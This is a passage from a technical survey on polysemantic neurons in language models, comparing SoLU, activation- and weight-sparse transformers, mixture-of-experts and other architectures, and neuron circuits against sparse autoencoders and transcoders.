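SoLU seemed to help most in the first layers. Despite considerable effort, the researchers had previously made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of any model, but they easily understood many early neurons in SoLU models. This fits the probe evidence that early layers contain many mixed neurons. The researchers did not report separate ratings for each layer, so the size of the improvement in early layers is unknown. The caution about weak activations also applies here, since early layers may have the most features that could be hidden this way.

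The researchers could check their explanations more thoroughly in a one-layer model, because a neuron there affects the output only through its own output weights. One neuron appeared to fire for base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. As expected, its output weights made tokens common in such strings more likely and common English words less likely.

Evidence for distinct groups of layers also comes from models without SoLU. Brown and colleagues compared layers of Pythia models using centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two layers represent the same set of inputs. In the 6.9B model, the first three layers were similar to one another, the last layer differed from the rest, and the remaining layers formed a third group. Early layers were also similar across models of different sizes, perhaps because they all have to combine tokens.

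The early group had three layers in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, although these models have 16, 24 and 32 layers in total. That is 19% of the layers in the 1B model but only 9% in the 6.9B model. If the early layers do the same job in each model, comparing models by relative depth can match layers that do different jobs. For example, a layer 15% of the way through would belong to the early group in the 1B model but to the middle group in the 6.9B model. In the 2.8B model, however, the early group had only two layers.

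### Token patterns in a six-layer SoLU model

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automatically described every neuron in a six-layer SoLU model, which avoids the risk of picking out only the clearest cases. They split each neuron's 20 top examples into two halves. From the first half, they removed text that wasn't necessary for the neuron to fire, and replaced the remaining important tokens with plausible alternatives to see which ones also activated it. They combined the results into a graph of the token sequences that activate the neuron, then used the graph to predict where the neuron would fire strongly in the other half.

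The average F1 of these predictions fell steadily with depth, from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.45 in the fourth and 0.37 in the sixth. A graph of token sequences suits neurons that combine tokens, so the decline supports the idea that early neurons do this. It doesn't show that later neurons are more polysemantic, because a neuron with one abstract feature would also score low. Foote and colleagues found that later neurons needed much more of the preceding text to fire and often responded to abstract concepts that many different words can express.

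Their graphs also show that SoLU doesn't eliminate mixing even at strong activations. One neuron's graph had three unconnected parts: a Dutch phrase with "betrokken", an English phrase similar to "a fun, over the top", and a Swedish phrase. The researchers present this as an example and don't report how many neurons had such graphs. They also didn't apply the method to a GELU model, so the study can't show how much SoLU reduced the mixing.

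### Polysemanticity without superposition

Elhage and colleagues saw their results as moderate but circumstantial evidence that superposition causes polysemanticity, because performance recovered once LayerNorm allowed features to overlap again. Later experiments at Anthropic showed that neurons can remain polysemantic even when superposition is impossible.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained with increasingly sparse activations, up to the point where only one neuron in a layer can be active at a time. Features then can't overlap as combinations of neurons, but many neurons still responded to several unrelated features. The researchers concluded that changes to the architecture cannot produce a fully monosemantic language model, though people have continued to design architectures with cleaner neurons as a goal.

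They explain the result with a model that has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. It is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

- **The neuron fires only for A.** The model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
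- **The neuron fires for A and B.** The model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it provides more information about the next token. In this model, a neuron is most informative when it fires half of the time, and one that fires only for a rare feature provides little information. If A instead occurs 70% of the time and the other features 10% each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.44 for a neuron that fires for A and B. Giving a common feature its own neuron can therefore lower the loss, while rare features are better represented by a shared neuron.

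The argument depends on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues note that a model trained to minimise squared error may do as well or better with monosemantic neurons. Toy networks usually minimise squared error, so they may make monosemantic neurons look easier to obtain than they are in language models.

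## Later transformer designs meant to have cleaner neurons

Several later designs have neurons that are easier to describe than those of ordinary transformers, mostly because very few neurons or weights take part in each prediction. The clearest result comes from a five-layer model trained on children's stories. The evidence from larger models is weaker because the measures used there are less informative about how many features a typical neuron responds to. Some mixing also remains elsewhere, such as in the residual stream.

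### Letting only eight neurons fire

SoLU weakens a neuron when others are more active, but doesn't switch it off. In *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), each MLP layer applies a ReLU, keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, so at most about one in a thousand is active on any token. SoLU models seem to hide features in small activations that a later step enlarges. Setting those activations to zero partly prevents this, because a zero can't be enlarged.

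To measure clarity, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe the text that activated a neuron most strongly. It then used the description to pick out ten new texts that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. The table shows its average accuracy on 100 random neurons per model, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 56.5% |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
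| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The ordinary models in this table differ only in width, which is rare in comparisons of language models. Using 32 times as many neurons raised accuracy by 10 points, with a standard error of about 4, so wider layers probably made neurons somewhat clearer. At the same width, the limit of eight active neurons added another 20 points. Both figures come from one training run per model.

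High accuracy doesn't prove that a neuron has a single meaning, because a description can mention two meanings and the test favoured strong activations. But the neurons were at least a random sample.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and found that making the layers about 2.3 times as wide could offset a cut in the number of active neurons from 64 to eight. At twice the width of the main model, however, 23% of neurons almost never fired.

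In an ordinary MLP trained to imitate the sparse one, each neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse model's neurons. This fits the idea that doing the same computation with fewer neurons makes them polysemantic.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted connections instead. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore took input from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the spreading of a feature over many of them.

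The researchers measured interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that perform a task. One of their 20 tasks was to decide whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm fixed as many neurons and other components as possible at their average values while keeping the task loss at a set level. The researchers then counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining components. At equal loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero.

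The circuit for quotation marks contains two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is active for either kind of mark, while the other has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Removing more weights from a model of fixed size shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant reduced both circuit size and loss. Each neuron in the wider sparse model also had fewer connections, so this result doesn't show that ordinary networks get cleaner neurons as they widen.

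Small circuits can also contain polysemantic neurons, since a neuron may have unrelated functions in other tasks. Gao and colleagues examined the components of the quotation circuit on the full range of training text and found that only some had a single meaning. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

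The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes that size as a barrier.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication with two-layer models, also mostly found smaller circuits, but it showed that searching for circuits can change what a component means. One component was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the extracted circuit. The search also found a circuit of about 30 components for the nonsensical task of ending a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The replication set removed components to zero instead of their average, which may have made the circuits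 less faithful. Even so, circuit size seems a poor guide to what neurons do in the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by testing single MLP weights across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The table shows how many nonzero weights reliably passed on new text:

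| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes weights easier to interpret, although most still had no reliable rule. The result is weaker evidence about neurons, because each weight of a polysemantic neuron could have a simple rule. For example, the neuron might detect cats through one weight and cars through another.

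### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are the only sparse design in this section that developers already use at scale. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared six of them with six dense models. The largest, Mixtral-8x7B, has about 47 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse probes for 58 token properties, such as being a verb or part of a LaTeX fraction.

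Probes that used a single neuron did much better in the mixture-of-experts models, where they often did nearly as well as probes that used many. Total size alone doesn't explain the advantage. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, and its neurons matched the properties better than those of OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion. Scores were also higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per layer, scored better than Mixtral, which uses two of eight.

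The method could exaggerate these differences because the researchers reported the best result for each property across all layers and experts, which favours models with more candidates, as in the Pythia study. For OLMoE, they took the best of 1,024 experts, each a group of neurons, compared with the best of 32 layers for OLMo-7B. The same problem affects the comparison between Mixtral, with 256 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 6,144.

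The second is that they tested each expert only on tokens the model had sent to it, which is reasonable because an expert's neurons don't run on other tokens. But if 90% of the tokens sent to an expert are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Unless the test balances verbs and other words, some of the score comes from the router, the component that chooses the experts.

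Herbst and colleagues therefore show that these models contain some very selective neurons, but they don't show how polysemantic the average neuron is. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other research, describe the active units of such models as still polysemantic. Some designs also try to have fewer neurons fire within each expert. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses ReLU in the experts and a router that favours experts in which few neurons would fire.

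### Experts with a single linear neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank each expert to one neuron and removed the nonlinearity. In this design, called sgatlin, a gating network scores all the neurons and selects eight. If *z* is the input vector, the layer's output is

Σ *gᵢ* **out**ᵢ (**in**ᵢ · *z*), summed over the selected neurons

Here **in**ᵢ and **out**ᵢ are the neuron's input and output weights, and *gᵢ* is its score from the gate. The full layer adds up several such sums. The gate combines two short lists of scores instead of scoring every neuron separately, so it can select from a million neurons using 2,000 scores.

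Without a gate, linear neurons would be of little use, because any number of them combined are equivalent to a single matrix. The gate makes the layer nonlinear by selecting different neurons for different inputs. Suppose one neuron outputs *x* and another always outputs zero. A gate that selects the first when *x* is positive and the second when *x* is negative computes ReLU(*x*), although both neurons are linear.

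Adding a nonlinearity to the neurons of a 1.2-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. This may be because a function such as ReLU silences some of the few neurons the gate has selected. Schug also found that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, sgatlin layers gave lower perplexity than dense or mixture-of-experts layers at equal computation. But current chips are built for dense calculations, so equal computation doesn't mean equal training time.

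The interpretability study was much smaller, with a four-layer model trained on children's stories. It also examined combinations of neurons rather than single ones. Schug compared the sets of neurons the gate selected for different tokens and found that it often selected similar sets for similar words. For example, the set for "dog" resembled those for other animals. Swapping in the set selected for a different noun had a moderate effect on which adjective the model predicted.

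These results show that the combinations carry meaning, but each neuron could still belong to many unrelated combinations. The study therefore does not establish whether sgatlin's neurons are less polysemantic than ordinary ones.

### Units that act like logical operations

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built units that combine two detectors, *A* and *B*, each with a value between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes *AB*, meaning "*A* and *B*", and the other computes *A*(1 − *B*), meaning "*A* but not *B*". If *A* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.1, the outputs are 0.09 and 0.81. The 125-million-parameter model performed about as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size, although Oskin trained each version only once.

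A penalty pushed the detectors towards 0 or 1, but at first it made most of them useless, because a detector that is always 0 incurs no penalty. Oskin fixed this by adding a second penalty on detectors that hardly vary and by letting each unit blend in some ordinary GELU. In the final model, 78% of the detectors in the MLP layers were "selective", meaning they were usually close to 0 or 1 and varied enough between tokens.

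This measures only how decisively a detector fires, so a selective detector could still respond to both cats and cars. A separate test looked at what the units write to the residual stream and found that only 39% clearly promoted a nameable category of words. A learned correction for each layer raised the share to 65%, but a unit that promotes one category can still respond to several features.

### Where mixing can remain

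Clean neurons can still read from a crowded residual stream. The stream in Korznikov and colleagues' model has only 256 coordinates, but each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons that write to it. If those neurons' output directions have equal length, Shi and colleagues' formula implies that each direction's squared overlaps with the others add up to at least 8,192/256 − 1, or 31, on average.

Weight-sparse training also affects the residual stream. Rotating the stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but it would fill a sparse model's weight matrices with nonzero values. Gao and colleagues found that activity in the stream became more concentrated in a few coordinates as they removed more weights.

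They also checked one case in which a feature might be split between layers. Two attention layers wrote to the same residual coordinate, which tracks how deeply lists are nested in code. Removing the second layer's contribution raised the loss by 0.004, but replacing that contribution with a rescaled copy of the first layer's raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the second layer was mostly repeating the first. The check covered only this coordinate and no MLP neurons.

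Weak contributions can be important in sparse models too. In the replication of the OpenAI study, the extracted circuits had smaller activations than the full model, so the final normalization step scaled them up more. A few components could then produce an effect that took many in the full model. When the replication kept the normalization at its original scale, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

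Herbst and colleagues accept that some superposition probably remains in mixture-of-experts models, perhaps between experts. Oskin tested directly whether concepts were spread over several units. He removed the combined output of a layer's "*A* and *B*" units, then added back a limited number of directions from it. In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the lost performance, and single units matched them closely. In the tenth and eleventh of the 12 layers, restoring that much took about 256 directions, and no single unit matched the important directions well. Simple features such as line breaks still had their own units in those layers, but more abstract features were spread over several units.

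In every layer, one direction accounted for at least 74% of the variation in this output. In the eleventh layer, restoring that direction alone recovered less than 4% of the lost performance, so most of the useful computation was in weaker activity. The test measures how many units carry a concept and does not measure how polysemantic each unit is.

Oskin then penalised units for being active at the same time. Changing a concept had required editing a median of 562 units, but now took only one, with no loss of quality. But the share of selective detectors fell from 78% to 62%, so giving a concept its own unit didn't make detectors more selective.

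## Using neurons to analyse large language models

Neurons in a large language model can be useful for analysis even if most of them are polysemantic. In a model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons account for nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form in simple sentences. This small set is enough because most of a neuron's other meanings are inactive in any one sentence. Neurons are much less suited to describing everything a model represents, and using them for this probably gets harder as models grow.

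### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of SAE features. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The task was subject–verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars" with "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it.

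To test a circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how strongly the model still favored the correct verb form. The resulting score, faithfulness, is 1 if the model favors the correct form as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does so only as strongly as when every neuron is set to its average. They also calculated completeness, which is the same score when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the remaining neurons can do the task without the circuit.

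The researchers chose neurons with a method called RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect as

(activation on the original sentence − activation on its pair) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the preference for the correct verb would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. RelP calculates it after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on that sentence. Llama's neurons need a further correction because each activation is the product of two factors. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves the gradient, so the contributions add up to 6.

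Both scores were nearly perfect with about 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total, and SAE circuits needed a similar number of features. An older attribution method, integrated gradients, had made neuron circuits look somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Earlier studies had also compared SAEs with the output of the MLP layer, where the second weight matrix has already mixed the neurons. Circuits of output coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as neuron circuits, as one would expect if the nonlinearity aligns features with neurons.

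A circuit of 200 neurons is still hard to interpret, partly because of the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness.

### Why mixed neurons can form small circuits

Neuron 12056 in layer 19 of Llama is part of the agreement circuit. Its negative activations mostly mark plural subjects in English, while its positive activations tend to occur on Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to". The neuron looks polysemantic across all text, but it works as a plural detector in an English sentence about secretaries, because those verbs don't occur there.

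Suppose a neuron has ten unrelated meanings, each present at one token in 1,000. When one is present, the chance that any of the other nine is also present is only about 0.9%, so an analyst who looks at a single token will rarely see two at once. Comparing paired sentences also removes neurons that respond equally to both, such as one that detects office jobs, so the circuit only has to explain the difference between singular and plural.

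A neuron's general description may be a poor guide to what it does in a circuit. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose effect depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron has almost no effect unless the answer ends in 7, but its automatic description, from the study by Choi and colleagues, is about years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents. Another has an effect when the tens digit is 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. Each neuron may have a single numerical feature that is broader than its description suggests.

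The researchers also traced how the model answered "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that earlier work using learned features had found in a different model. Changing a group's activations changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

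These interventions are strong evidence that the chosen neurons do what their labels suggest in this task. But the other 234 neurons remain unexplained, and the researchers had already excluded 12 neurons that were active in every task. One neuron in the "Dallas" group mainly responds to Houston. In another task, which involved finding opposites in nine languages, the researchers identified neurons for the language and for properties such as temperature, but none that represented "opposite" in general.

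### Replacing neurons with learned features

SAEs and transcoders have many more units than a layer has neurons, so features that share a neuron could each get their own unit. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares these units with MLP neurons. The table gives its results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The description score measures how well a language model, given a short summary of a unit, can predict when that unit is active. Explained variance is the share of variation in the layer's output that the units reproduce.

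| Units | Description score | Explained variance | Interpretable to a human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.71 | 100% | 14 of 50 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.77 | 16% | 18 of 50 |
| SAE | 0.78 | 70% | 15 of 50 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 64% | 27 of 50 |

Neurons in a model with random weights had a description score of 0.68, so the differences between the trained units are small but not trivial. Ignoring weak activations almost eliminated the difference between neurons and learned features. Only one person rated the units, without knowing where they came from. That rater found more interpretable units in the transcoder, but 16 of the 27 responded to surface patterns such as particular words.

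Learned features have a clearer advantage over neurons at weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked which unit a new passage belonged to. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder units when the ten passages were the strongest examples, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, on a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, while the transcoder had cleaner units for "red" that each combined two to four neurons.

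Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found a larger advantage for SAEs in Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. They scored each unit by comparing the distributions of its activations for different concepts, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For 14 topics, Gemma's own units averaged 0.41, an SAE with about 16,000 units averaged 0.62, and one with about 65,000 averaged 0.68. About 18% of the smaller SAE's most active units were still the same for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, compared with 38% of the model's own units.

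However, the units that Fereidouni and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream. There is much less reason to expect features to align with single coordinates there than in an MLP layer, so the study probably exaggerates how much an SAE improves on MLP neurons. The score also gives a 1 to any unit that fires for only one concept, which favours units that rarely fire.

They also tested whether SAEs make it easier to remove one concept without affecting others. With their own method, SAEs did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. In the DeepSeek model, though, working through the SAE made text prediction considerably worse, raising perplexity by between 1.3 and 7.1, compared with less than 0.3 when they changed the model's own units.

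### Errors and costs of learned features

An SAE or transcoder only approximates the model, whereas neurons are part of it. The SAE in the table leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the one that Ye and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B leaves 41%. This missing part can affect the model's predictions more or less than its size suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to the layer's output. The resulting model reproduced the original's predictions better than one built from transcoders, even though it reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. So some of what a transcoder captures seems to have little effect on predictions.

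Learned features also depend on how researchers train them. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million units each, only about 22,000 units had a close match in the other transcoder. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about half of the matching units closely resembled a neuron. With another training method, about 67,000 of 262,144 units matched, and most of the matching units didn't resemble neurons. Under both methods, most units had no close match.

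*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that some odd SAE behaviour comes from the training objective. An optimal unit never fires only when another unit is already active, so an optimal SAE can't give "animal" one unit and "dog" another that fires only alongside it, even if the model represents both features in that way. Real SAEs met the mathematical conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them as the data became less similar to the training data. This is a problem for analysts studying how a model behaves on unusual inputs.

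Transcoders are also expensive to train. Ye and colleagues say that training them for every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model costs too much for academic researchers. A transcoder with 262,144 units for one layer of Gemma 3 27B has about 2.8 billion weights. Transcoders for all 62 layers would have about 175 billion, more than six times as many as the model itself. Neurons require no such training, although describing them still takes computation.

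### Three uses of neurons

How much polysemanticity matters depends on the analyst's goal. Someone looking for a neuron that matches a known concept needs only one suitable neuron, even if the average neuron is polysemantic. Larger models help because they have more neurons to choose from and more neurons with close counterparts in other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared single neurons with transcoder units on 113 classification tasks, including sentiment and programming languages. In all eight models they compared, the bestneuron did better on average than the best transcoder unit.

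A neuron can score well for a concept and still respond to other things, as polysemantic phrase neurons in early layers do. If an analyst used such a neuron to detect deception, for instance, its other meanings could cause false alarms. Transcoders are a better choice than neurons for specific phrases in early layers. Some SAE units have the same problem as neurons because they fail to distinguish the meanings of a word.

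The total number of meanings a neuron has matters less when tracing one behaviour, because only a few are active at a time. The main difficulty is in the early layers, where identifying even one phrase may take a combination of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski built circuits from transcoder units for Gemma 3 27B and found that 72% of the units in the last third of the layers closely matched a neuron, compared with only 15% in the first third. An analyst would probably need to interpret early-layer neurons in groups.

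Neuron circuits can work in models larger than Llama 3.1 8B. In the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron circuit to trace the model's expressions of distress after it repeatedly failed to solve impossible puzzles. One neuron in the circuit fires on words such as "apologies" and makes the model more likely to write "apologize". But they used another language model to select neurons related to apology and distress, so the example doesn't show that most of the circuit was readable. It also doesn't show whether circuits need more neurons as models grow.

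Accounting for everything a model represents is the hardest use of neurons, because the analyst can't ignore meanings that are inactive on a particular input. The falling share of matched neurons is a problem here because the remaining neurons appear to become more mixed. Wider layers don't reliably help either. Ye and colleagues tested in five models whether changing neurons could alter one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, while leaving others, such as its continent, unchanged. Models with wider MLP layers did not consistently do better.

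Learned features are more promising for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, a use that *Position* (2025) advocates for SAEs. But a list of SAE features is incomplete too, because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly and learn different features in different training runs. A unit that recurs across runs and changes the model's behaviour when altered is better evidence than one that only has a clear description.

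### Beyond the models measured so far

The largest language model in this report whose individual neurons people rated is Anthropic's 50-billion-parameter model from 2022, where SoLU brought only a small and uncertain improvement. Two studies made indirect measurements in somewhat larger models. Voita and colleagues counted neurons that detect single words in a 66-billion-parameter model, and Ait Hou and Hwa compared activations for words with several meanings in a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither study measured what share of the neurons is polysemantic.

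Newer research from AI developers doesn't necessarily use larger models. In an October 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders in dense models of up to 27 billion parameters, using Google DeepMind's transcoders for the largest. Anthropic researchers have also studied learned features in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that track the number of characters in a line. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest each followed a single neuron. Some features of commercial models may therefore also have matching neurons, but this doesn't show how polysemantic the other neurons are.

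Extending the measured trends to the strongest current models is risky even if the trends continue. At the measured rates, a 100-fold increase in the number of neurons would reduce the matched share to between 10% and 25% of its value in the largest model tested.

It's also unclear whether to count all the neurons in a mixture-of-experts model or only those active at once. Shabalin and Piotrowski say most open frontier models use this design. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, only about 8% of a layer's neurons process each token. If the total matters, its neurons may have room for many narrow features, but if the active number matters, the model is more like a much smaller dense one.

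Training could also change the trends, as it apparently did in the vision model DINOv3. The matching study covered only base models, but developers of closed models could run the same test on their finished models.
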